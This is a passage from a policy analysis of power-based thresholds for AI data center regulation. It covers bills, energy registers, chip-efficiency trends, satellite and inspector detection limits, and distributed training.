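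Two other bills set thresholds for different purposes. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026) concerns the power sources that supply data centers of 20 megawatts, and it covers private companies that own or operate one, or plan to within five years. Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a federal tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Her office estimates that the tax would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Techstrong IT. That corresponds to 176 terawatt-hours of taxed electricity a year, or an average draw of 20 gigawatts.

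### A moratorium with a physical test for AI

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* has the most elaborate definition. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws on product safety, jobs and the environment. A site would count as an AI data center if it were used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", whatever its power. It would also count if its maximum rated capacity or peak load were above 20 megawatts and it were equipped either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or to cool its hardware with liquid.

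An inspector can check the second test by looking at cables and pipes, without relying on what an operator claims about its customers. AI servers need a lot of power per rack. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.4 kilowatts, so two in one rack draw up to about 20.8 kilowatts.

An operator could try to avoid the physical test by building racks for one air-cooled H100 server each, but that would take more floor space and would not work for NVIDIA's newer 72-chip cabinets. The test can also cover facilities that aren't mainly for AI, because one powerful rack is enough, and this is a serious flaw in a ban on construction. A bank with a 25-megawatt data center and a single 20-kilowatt rack would own an "artificial intelligence data center", and so would a weather service with a 25-megawatt liquid-cooled supercomputer.

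The bill counts connected or neighboring sites as one if the same company owns or controls them, which prevents an operator from dividing a campus into 19-megawatt parcels. It counts distant sites separately. The Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy, water, finances and jobs, and could use subpoenas and inspections to check the information. Even this bill would not require the reports to include the number or type of chips.

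In March, the Associated Press judged the moratorium unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, published by WRTV, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on June 24 (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

| Rule or bill | Threshold | Power it counts | Who gets the information | Does it separate AI? |
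|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | 500 kW | Rated power of installed IT equipment | Commission and member states; the public sees totals | No |
| UK bill, 2025 | 1 MW, or 10 MW for in-house sites | Rated IT load | Regulator | No |
| US order, 2025 | Over 100 MW | New load for AI | No required report | Yes, by purpose |
| Texas law, 2025 | 75 MW | Requested connection at one site | Utility | No |
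| S.5054 | 25 MW | "Power demand", undefined | Federal agencies or state, then the public | Only for tax |
| Durbin bill | 25 MW | Peak demand per site | States; federal agencies get totals | No |
| Moratorium bill | Over 20 MW, with a rack or cooling test | Maximum capacity or peak load | Energy Department, then the public | Yes, by use or equipment |

### Declaring every data center above 5 megawatts

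In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart discuss requiring each country in an international agreement to declare the location of all its medium and large data centers, for example those above 5 megawatts. They reject this as the main method and would rather track the chips from the factory onward.

One of their objections is that the declaration would cover sensitive government sites, such as those that run classified networks, and countries may refuse to let foreign inspectors in. S.5054 supports this concern, because it exempts data centers that serve only the federal government, including those of the intelligence agencies, even though its register is domestic and concerns water and electricity. An AI treaty could copy the exemption, but a government could then put illegal chips in an exempt building, and Scher and Thiergart are chiefly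 worried about governments that cheat.

Scher and Thiergart also expect the register to contain hundreds or thousands of sites, most of them without AI chips. Inspectors would have to establish whether each site had such chips and what the chips were used for, so they think it might be easier to monitor the chips from the start. The EU alone has about 2,140 eligible sites, which fits their estimate, though the EU threshold is ten times lower.

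Developers might also divide a training run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers of 5,000 each, which need about 6 megawatts apiece. A 5-megawatt threshold would cover those sites but not 25 data centers of 4,000 H100s each, which need about 4.8 megawatts apiece. A site of that size uses about as much power as 4,400 American homes, and a government could supply it without attracting much attention.

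The gap is much wider for the later draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which begins monitoring above 16 H100s. With their servers, that many H100s draw 16 to 21 kilowatts, so a 5-megawatt declaration threshold is roughly 240 to 310 times higher. No practical power register could enforce the treaty's threshold, because 20 kilowatts is the load of about 18 homes.

Scher and Thiergart want to monitor data center construction as well as chips, but they accept that focusing on data centers may be enough within one country, where operators are less able to hide. This seems right for the largest sites, because a company has to request a 300-megawatt grid connection. A state with its own power plants and a secret budget could build without making such a request.

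### How much data center power goes to AI?

Part of the case against a 5-megawatt declaration depends on how many data centers do no AI work. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate, now old, that more than 80 percent of data center power went to uses other than AI.

The European Commission cites an International Energy Agency projection that allows a rough update of AI's share. Data centers consumed about 415 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2024, and the agency expected them to consume 945 by 2030, mainly because of the accelerated computing that AI uses. If AI used 20 percent of the 2024 total, the most that is consistent with the Goldman Sachs figure, and accounts for all growth after that, its share would be about 39 percent in 2026 (214 of 546 terawatt-hours, assuming steady growth) and 65 percent in 2030.

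These numbers are high for that projection because some of the growth comes from other computing, but they could still be too low if companies have built AI data centers faster than the agency expected. AI's share of power also differs from its share of sites, because AI companies concentrate their chips in very large buildings. AI could use 40 percent of the electricity even if most data centers above 5 megawatts held few AI chips. The objection about irrelevant sites is probably still sound at 5 megawatts and weaker at 100.

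The European register cannot supply a measured share because its form has no field for AI, and S.5054's disclosures would have the same gap.

### What an energy register would need to add

The shortest useful addition to these registers would be the number and model of AI chips at each site. A regulator could use this information to calculate H100-equivalents or Total Processing Performance in whatever number format the law uses. Power alone leaves too wide a range of possible computing capacity, since H20s need almost four times as much power as H100s for the same arithmetic, and a storage facility with the same load may have no AI chips.

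This would also address much of Scher and Thiergart's complaint about irrelevant sites. The megawatt threshold would only determine which operators fill in the form. Those without AI chips would enter zero, and inspectors could spot-check their sites and spend the rest of their time on the others.

The register would also need the names of the companies that control the chips. The EU form records the owner and operator of the building, but in a colocation site the machines belong to tenants, and a cloud company's largest customer may use most of a site it does not own. The AI Now Institute's *Require Comprehensive Reporting* comes closest to covering these companies. It would require every data center project, regardless of power draw, to name its developers, shell companies, financiers and operators "and/or end users" in a public database. The "and/or" leaves it unclear whether an operator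 could omit the end users.

Twenty-five sites that each report 4.8 megawatts look harmless separately, but fast links between them can let them work on one job. A field for the speed and destination of each site's largest data connections would help identify such groups, although an operator could lease more network capacity later.

Annual reports are slow compared with AI construction. Under S.5054, operators would have until December 31 to report on the preceding calendar year, so officials might not receive the figures for January 2027 until the end of 2028. The bill requires advance notice of new sites but not of expansions, and Colossus 1 doubled its computing capacity in less than six months. The quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, which would have included plans for the next six months, were much better suited to this pace.

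Operators will resist most of these additions. In *The Data Center Industry Needs Its Own FracFocus-Style Transparency Initiative*, Collins proposed in July 2026 that companies voluntarily publish each site's monthly electricity and water use. He modeled the proposal on a database in which oil and gas companies disclose the chemicals they pump into wells, and he explicitly left out chip counts, customer identities, proprietary workloads and real-time server use. Those exclusions are reasonable if the purpose is to calm local arguments about water and power bills, but they cover nearly everything an AI regulator would want.

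European operators have worried about confidentiality even with a form limited to energy and site data. A register that included chip counts would probably have to keep those counts confidential, as the EU does with its site data, and give a named AI authority access to them. Operators could report public energy figures and confidential chip figures on the same form.

### Electricity that never crosses the grid

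Large-load rules reach data centers through their utilities, which works only when the electricity comes from the grid. A data center might draw 15 megawatts from the grid and generate another 30 with its own gas turbines behind the meter (on its own side of the utility's meter). Its load would be 45 megawatts, but a register of grid connections above 25 megawatts would miss it. A site with no grid connection would not appear in a utility's records, whatever its size.

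Other rules handle this better because they measure at the building. EU operators must meter energy at the main supply and at every additional one, including backup generators. The Salinas tax would cover electricity generated on site as well as electricity from a utility. S.5054 would require operators to report what percentage of their power came from each type of on-site source, based on actual operation, but the bill does not define "power demand". If an operator could read the term as demand on the grid, the site in the example would be below 25 megawatts and would not have to report its turbines.

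Environmental permits can fill some of the gap, since most on-site generation burns fuel. Lev and colleagues note that the UK's emissions trading scheme applies to sites whose combustion units have a combined thermal input above 20 megawatts. At 40 percent efficiency, that is 8 megawatts of electricity. The threshold is based on rated capacity, so units that seldom run still count. A regulator who compared these permits with a list of grid connections would find most large sites that appear on only one list. Many of those sites would be factories or hospitals, however, and a data center powered only by its own fuel-free generation would be on neither list.

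Scher and Thiergart think a state could, with some difficulty, secretly assemble hundreds of megawatts for a distributed training run. They mention that the US Navy has at least 100 nuclear reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. A register based on utility records would be useless against such a state, and one based on operators' own reports would work only if inspectors could find undeclared sites.

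## How fast does chip efficiency weaken a megawatt threshold?

A power threshold fixes how much electricity a site can use, but chip makers keep increasing how much arithmetic a chip does per watt. The owner of a site just below the threshold can therefore add computing capacity by replacing old chips with new ones, without using any more power. The capacity that a fixed threshold allows after t years is:

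capacity = power in watts × today's operations per second per watt × g^t

Here g is the yearly efficiency gain. If new chips do 40 percent more operations per watt each year, g is 1.4.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus had a 16-bit peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025 and needed about 300 megawatts, including cooling. That gives a starting efficiency of about 670 billion FLOP/s per watt. A 10-megawatt site with the same equipment would have a capacity of 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 6,700 H100-equivalents.

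### Measured growth rates

Published values of g range from about 1.25 to 1.6, partly because some describe chips and others describe whole sites.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that chip efficiency at 16 bits rises 40 percent a year, which doubles it every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40 percent but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29 percent a year. The longer doubling time may be for a different number format, since *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites 2.7 years for graphics chips doing 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips also says that NVIDIA's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, which is a gain of 32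 percent a year.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a higher rate, 1.6, and cites Epoch AI for it. But in Epoch AI's current overview, 1.6 is the yearly growth in performance per chip. Performance per watt grows more slowly because each generation of chips also draws more power, so 1.6 is probably too high a rate for it in any single number format.

For whole sites, Pilz and colleagues studied 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they opened, between 2019 and 2025. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year and power 2.0-fold, which implies a g of 1.25. They also measured efficiency directly and got 1.34, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.25 to 1.43, which is the better figure to use. Most of the difference is due to rounding. They report that power doubled every 13 months, which is 1.9-fold a year, and 2.5 divided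 by 1.9 is 1.32.

Whole sites gain efficiency more slowly than the best chips partly because their owners do not always buy the most efficient chip available. In 2024 the most efficient was Meta's own MTIA, with up to 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt at 16 bits, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100 that filled most large sites.

A more recent estimate comes from the growth of the largest AI data centers. Since mid-2024, the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and the record for IT power has doubled every ten months, according to its *AI energy use*. Together, these rates imply a g of 1.43. This is weak evidence, because different sites can hold the two records and Epoch usually calculates a site's capacity from its power.

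### Ten megawatts over five years

The table shows these rates applied to the 10-megawatt site with 6,700 H100-equivalents, assuming the owner replaces all the chips with the latest ones by the end of the fifth year.

| Yearly gain (g) | Capacity doubles every | Growth in five years | H100-equivalents after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 3.1 years | 3.1-fold | 20,000 |
| 1.34 | 2.4 years | 4.3-fold | 29,000 |
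| 1.4 | 2.1 years | 5.4-fold | 36,000 |
| 1.6 | 1.5 years | 10.5-fold | 70,000 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 3.4 after five years and would differ by a factor of 12 after ten, so a legislature that wants a threshold to last a decade needs to know which rate is right.

A fixed power threshold, such as 10 megawatts, works roughly like a limit on the hardware budget. Epoch AI finds that computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar spent on AI chips buys chips that use about as much power as before. The threshold is therefore useful for identifying companies that spend heavily on AI, but much less useful for limiting what the hardware can do.

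### The chips of 2025 and 2026

Recent chips show how much g depends on the number format. The table gives each chip's peak rate, without sparsity, divided by its rated power, in trillions of operations per second per watt.

| Chip | Rated power | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | No 4-bit rating |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| GB300 (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
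| Rubin (2026) | About 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* reports that the GB300 is as fast as its predecessor in 16-bit and 8-bit formats but has a higher rated power, so it does less computation per rated watt in those formats. The improvements were in 4-bit arithmetic and memory.

The rates for Rubin come from NVIDIA. The power figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, which reported guidance of roughly 1.8 kilowatts per chip before full production began. If the final chip draws more than that at full speed, its efficiency is lower than in the table.

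From the H100 to Rubin, operations per watt rose over four years by a factor of 1.6 at 16 bits (12 percent a year) and 3.4 at 8 bits (36 percent a year). Developers who move from 8-bit arithmetic on H100s to 4-bit arithmetic on Rubins get 6.9 times as many operations per watt, an increase of 62 percent a year. The same two chips therefore give a g of 1.12, 1.36 or 1.62, depending on the precision used on each. Total Processing Performance, the export-control measure, also gives 1.36, which is close to the rate for whole sites.

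Sparsity can also distort such comparisons. NVIDIA lists a 72-chip GB200 cabinet at 360 petaFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and the newer 72-chip Rubin cabinet at 288, but only the GB200 figure includes sparsity. Without it, the GB200 figure is 180.

Peak arithmetic rates also understate how fast chips are improving at serving users. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both totals include purchases of more chips, but the gap between them comes from better memory and communication. NVIDIA, which makes both chips, projects that Rubin will produce up to ten times as much text per megawatt as the GB200 for one AI model. The 8-bit peak rate per chip rose only 3.5-fold, so even half the projected gain would exceed the increase in peak arithmetic. A power threshold meant to limit the number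 of AI agents would therefore weaken faster than one meant to limit training.

### Where the gains come from

The 6.9-fold gain from the H100 to Rubin combines three factors. A factor of 1.6 comes from more 16-bit arithmetic per watt, through smaller transistors and better design. A factor of 2.2 comes from devoting more of the chip to short numbers. Rubin runs 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while the H100 runs twice as fast. The last factor, 2, comes from using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones.

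Using number formats with fewer bits cannot produce such efficiency gains for much longer. The formats common in AI have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further.

Better cooling can also save only a little more power. In a typical large AI data center at peak load, Epoch AI estimates that a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its AI chips. Network switches and other computing equipment multiply this by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4, so the whole site needs 2.44 watts for each watt that reaches an AI chip. If cooling and losses fell to zero, a site with a fixed power supply could hold 1.4 times as many chips, a one-time gain equal to about one year of progress at Epoch's rate of 40 percent a year. Pilz and colleagues put the actual contribution at less than 5 percent a year. Thresholds set in IT load, like those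 in the EU and the British bill, exclude this gain.

Smaller transistors can help for longer, though perhaps slowly. Much of a chip's energy goes into charging the tiny wires between transistors, and the energy per wire depends on its length and the square of the voltage. According to Ho and colleagues, the electronics industry's 2022 roadmap projects that the spacing of transistor gates will shrink from 48 nanometers to 38 by 2037, and that the voltage will fall from about 0.7 volts today to 0.6. If wires shrink in proportion to the spacing, these changes cut the energy per wire by a factor of only 1.7 in 15 years, or less than 4 percent a year. Ho and colleagues consider the spacing projection pessimistic, since physics allows much smaller transistors.

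Chip design has more room for efficiency gains. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Ho and colleagues assume that at least a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, about ten times as many as a bare multiplication circuit needs. The rest handle control and other functions. Designers can remove some of this overhead by specializing the chip, but it then becomes useful for fewer tasks.

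### How far conventional chips can go

Ho and colleagues estimated the highest efficiency that conventional chips could ever reach. They multiplied the minimum energy a transistor needs to switch reliably by the number of switches in one 4-bit operation, which they assumed to be between 30 and 3,000, and added the energy for charging the wires. They repeated this calculation many times, drawing each quantity at random from its plausible range.

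Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A joule is one watt for one second, so this is also the number of operations per second per watt. They assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which puts the 16-bit limit at 2.9 × 10^14, or about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. One standard deviation is a factor of about five in either direction, so the limit could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

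Rubin has already achieved a 1.6-fold gain at 16 bits, which leaves a further gain of about 130-fold before the limit. Chips would reach the limit in about 17 years if g is 1.34, and in about 10 if it is 1.6. The limit does not apply to chips that work on different principles, such as reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. Ho and colleagues left such chips out because they would require a fundamental redesign.

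Physical limits on chip efficiency therefore won't keep a 10-megawatt threshold effective. With today's overhead for servers and cooling, a 10-megawatt site full of chips at the central efficiency limit would have a computing capacity of 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is about four-fifths of the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026, when Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put that site's IT load at 946 megawatts.

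At the same efficiency limit, a site with 500 kilowatts of IT load, the EU's reporting threshold, would have about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, slightly below the 10^20 in the 2023 US order. The comparison is rough because the limit is uncertain, but a legislature that wants a fixed power threshold to catch every site above 10^20 FLOP/s for decades would have to set it nearer 500 kilowatts than 10 megawatts. That would fill the register with small sites that have nothing to do with AI.

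### How 10^20 operations per second and 100 megawatts drift apart

For facilities using H100s, the 2023 reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second and the 100-megawatt definition in the 2025 US permitting order corresponded to about the same size. H100s need an IT load of 100 to 130 megawatts to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. The figures for Colossus, which include cooling, imply 150 megawatts.

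There are two ways to estimate the power of a whole Rubin site. NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt site of its own design can hold 40,000 Rubins, which is 2.5 kilowatts per chip. Applying Epoch AI's overhead factor of 2.44 to a 1.8-kilowatt chip gives 4.4 kilowatts per chip, or about 23,000 Rubins in 100 megawatts. If the chips drew 1.8 kilowatts, NVIDIA's design would leave only 0.7 kilowatts per chip for servers, networks and cooling, so it probably either runs the chips at lower power or excludes some overhead from the 100 megawatts. The table shows how much power a site needs to reach 10^20 operations per second.

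| Site | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, as at Colossus | 150 MW | 75 MW | No 4-bit rating |
| Rubins, with Epoch AI's overhead | 110 MW | 25 MW | 13 MW |
| Rubins, in NVIDIA's design | 63 MW | 14 MW | 7 MW |

The two thresholds are still fairly close at 16 bits, but they have moved apart in the formats that developers now use for training. A 50-megawatt site full of Rubins has an 8-bit peak of 2.0 to 3.5 × 10^20 operations per second, at least twice the 2023 threshold, but is only half the minimum size of a "Data Center Project" under the 2025 order. The 25-megawatt disclosure threshold in S.5054 could also miss a site with an 8-bit peak of exactly 10^20, which needs only 14 to 25 megawatts.

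The capacity threshold has the opposite problem, since it covers smaller and smaller data centers over time. If g stays at 1.34, a site of 10^20 FLOP/s would need 150 megawatts at the start, 35 after five years and 8 after ten. By then a threshold meant to cover a few enormous data centers would cover many ordinary ones.

An operator under a strict power limit might also improve efficiency faster than past rates suggest. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that the electricity to run an H100 at full power for five years cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price, so most buyers had little reason to pay extra for efficiency. Under a power limit, saving power would let the operator install more chips.

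### Lowering the threshold every year

To keep the permitted capacity constant, a regulator has to divide the threshold by g every year, which cuts it by a fraction of 1 − 1/g.

| Yearly gain (g) | Yearly cut | 100 MW becomes, after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 33 MW |
| 1.34 | 25% | 23 MW |
| 1.4 | 29% | 19 MW |
| 1.6 | 38% | 10 MW |

These cuts hold constant only the amount of arithmetic. The threshold would have to fall faster to account for better training methods.

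Officials revised the old computer export limit every 20.5 months on average. If they revised a power threshold that often, they would have to cut it by about 39 percent each time to keep the permitted computing capacity constant if g is 1.34, and by 55 percent if g is 1.6. A legislature could avoid repeated votes by writing a yearly percentage cut into the law, but any error in the percentage would compound. If the law assumed 1.34, the permitted capacity would grow 2.4-fold in five years if the true rate was 1.6, and shrink by 29 percent if it was 1.25.

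A falling threshold also catches old sites that have not changed. If the threshold starts at 100 megawatts and falls by 25 percent a year, an 80-megawatt site with about 53,000 H100s is below it at first but above it a year later, when the threshold is 75 megawatts. The rule could instead set each site's threshold by the year its chips were released, but the regulator would then have to know which chips are in the building.

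## What can inspectors and outside observers measure?

A threshold that depends on the age of the chips works only if the regulator can find out which chips a building contains. An outside observer can estimate a site's power fairly well, guess at its chips from what the owner has bought, and only calculate its operations per second. An inspector inside the building can get more accurate information, but only if someone knows the building exists.

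### Power

The electric utility has the best figures on power draw because it meters the site. Its records also show whether the load is steady day and night, although a steady load alone doesn't distinguish a data center from a factory or a cold store. An outsider needs the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government may refuse.

Planned sites are harder to trace. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, a company that tracks US energy projects, notes that there is no public list of data center projects like the one for power plants. Developers often work through holding companies with unrelated names, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC.

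Epoch AI looks for three things in satellite images: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. It then estimates power from the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. Epoch's model put their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit implies almost the same figure. Where Epoch had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were 77 to 118 percent of it. But Epoch adjusted the model partly to fit those cases, so errors on new sites could be larger. Manufacturers' specifications are consistent with errors of up to a factor of two in either direction.

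Power estimates based on cooling equipment depend heavily on the type of equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Air-quality permits help outside observers estimate a site's power because they list its backup generators, but the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup capacity than their peak load. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

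### Chips

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's data to work out how much of the world's AI hardware open sources can account for. They report that Epoch had located the facilities housing about 3 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 percent. It had traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to an owning company. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixed group of smaller and unknown owners.

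Epoch AI estimates chip purchases by dividing the chip makers' revenue among buyers. NVIDIA has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Analysts have estimated each customer's share, and Epoch checks the results against the customers' capital spending. It attributes 21 percent of NVIDIA's 2025 data center revenue to Microsoft. This is a sensible way to estimate totals, but it doesn't identify individual chips, and Epoch doesn't model how many chips smugglers bring into China.

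Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show where they are or who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company, not the developer that uses them. NVIDIA records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server manufacturer, and the chips may be put into use months later. The unnamed owners include dozens of small cloud companies and what NVIDIA calls "sovereign AI" projects, which foreign governments support. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, these projects made up around 15 percent of NVIDIA's AI sales in 2025, and companies seem to own most of them.

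Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving on the order of a million untraced. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose. A million H100s would have about the capacity of the Abilene site, the second largest that Epoch knows of.

Epoch has since found many more sites. Its list grew from 75 sites on August 4, 2026, to 86 in mid-September and 99 in late November, with a combined IT capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. The latest estimate is that the list covers 45 percent of computing capacity. The earlier estimate of 15 percent was a share of chips, so the two are not directly comparable. Coverage had already reached 44 percent in September, so the newest additions barely kept pace with construction elsewhere. The 99 sites average about 160 megawatts each, and Epoch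 expects that it is missing many sites below 100 megawatts.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors count a data center's chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They think this could start immediately if governments granted access. Baker and colleagues note that data centers already have security cameras. They also suggest comparing the building with its design documents to check for undeclared rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Suppliers' records are another source of evidence, since a data center needs many specialized components besides chips.

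### Operations per second

Nobody outside a building can measure its operations per second. Observers multiply the number of chips by the rate on the datasheet, and if they don't know the number, they first have to derive it from the power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

Epoch usually infers the type of chip from the owner and the opening date, so a wrong guess about the type causes an error in the estimate. The table uses Epoch's estimates from September and November 2026 to show the variation in computing capacity per megawatt.

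| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Google, Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Oracle, Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that it uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. An observer who assumed NVIDIA B200s instead would infer about 220,000 from the same 170 megawatts, nearly three times as many. The direct estimate of 81,000 is also lower than the 100,000 implied by 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity in late November, probably because Colossus 2 had grown in the meantime. At 81,000, the site is below the 2023 US order's threshold when measured in 16-bit operations but above it when measured in 8-bit operations.

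An inspector who has counted a facility's chips and read their model numbers can work out most of its computing capacity from a datasheet. The law would still have to specify which number format to use, because measurement can't determine that.

### How small a site can observers find?

The best-known test is by Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 built a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centers or something else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

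The paper doesn't give the size of the whole sample or the number of sites above 10 megawatts. Both matter, because a perfect score on ten sites is compatible with a true detection rate of 75 percent, while a perfect score on a hundred sites is compatible with a rate of about 97 percent. The paper also doesn't report how often the program mistook another building for a data center, which would determine how many false leads inspectors had to follow.

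The evidence is even weaker for sites below 10 megawatts, because the test included only four. A program that recognized half of all small sites would still miss all four about once in 16 tries. The largest of the four had 3.2 megawatts, so the test can't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection starts to fail.

Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that cooling equipment can make an AI hall conspicuous. A 10-megawatt hall fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a 2,000-square-meter building with an array of them looks unusual. Smaller sites use more ordinary equipment, so they stand out less.

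| Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common | Data centers above this size worldwide, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 kW | Small packaged units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

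The counts for 10 megawatts and 100 kilowatts come from Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data center industry, and cover data centers of every kind. Koopmanschap and Barten derived the middle row from the other two. Pilz and Heim were only 70 percent confident in the range for 10 megawatts and thought it was probably too low, because their data lacked Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Hanso's *More than Meets the AI* (2025) supports their view, reporting that China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023. That is nearly twice the low end of the worldwide range, although those classes may not start at exactly 10 megawatts.

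The range is also three years old, and Epoch's 99 sites can't replace it because they are all AI data centers and most are far above 10 megawatts. An inspectorate that wanted to visit every data center of that size today should therefore expect well over a thousand, most with few or no AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten infer from this evidence that observers can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and that detection gets much harder below that. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single analysis of open sources, which shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish whether more effort could reveal smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. If the owner is actively hiding the site, they think that even one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go unnoticed.

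### How much computing fits into 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten state their limit in H100-equivalents, but the evidence for it concerns power and cooling. A site's power draw corresponds to its capacity in H100-equivalents only if its chips are H100s. If the smallest site observers can find remains 10 megawatts, the computing capacity they can miss grows with each generation of chips, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

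A 10-megawatt site could hold about 6,700 H100s, or enough of NVIDIA's Rubin chips to equal between 20,000 and 35,000 H100s, counted in 8-bit operations. The exact Rubin figure depends on how much power the rest of the building needs.

Computing capacity per megawatt is projected to rise at some sites and fall at others. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,300 per megawatt, 2.7 times the figure for September 2026. At Horinger, Epoch expects capacity per megawatt to fall slightly by early 2028. A country that has to rely on less efficient chips can therefore fit less computing capacity under a 10-megawatt detection limit.

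The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues bans runs of 10^24 FLOP or more, but satellite images alone could not enforce that ban because their detection limit is already much too high. A 10-megawatt site full of H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in little more than four days at 40 percent of its peak rate, and a site full of Rubins could do it in 10 to 17 hours with 8-bit numbers.

### Training spread across sites

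A threshold for each facility assumes that a large training run needs a large facility. This used to be a safe assumption because developers usually train many copies of a model at once, each on different data, and the copies exchange corrections after every step to stay identical. For a large model, this means moving hundreds of gigabytes every few seconds, which is easy inside a data center but very hard between cities.

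This is why the rules include networking conditions. For example, the 2023 order's threshold of 100 gigabits per second left out machines whose links seemed too slow for training a large model together. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes one such proposal as explicitly meant to make it difficult to train across several sets of chips that are each below the threshold.

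Newer training methods need much less communication. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging the accumulated changes with the others. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the consequences for governance, finds that such methods often reduce the need to synchronize by a factor of up to 500. In principle, this allows training over ordinary internet connections.

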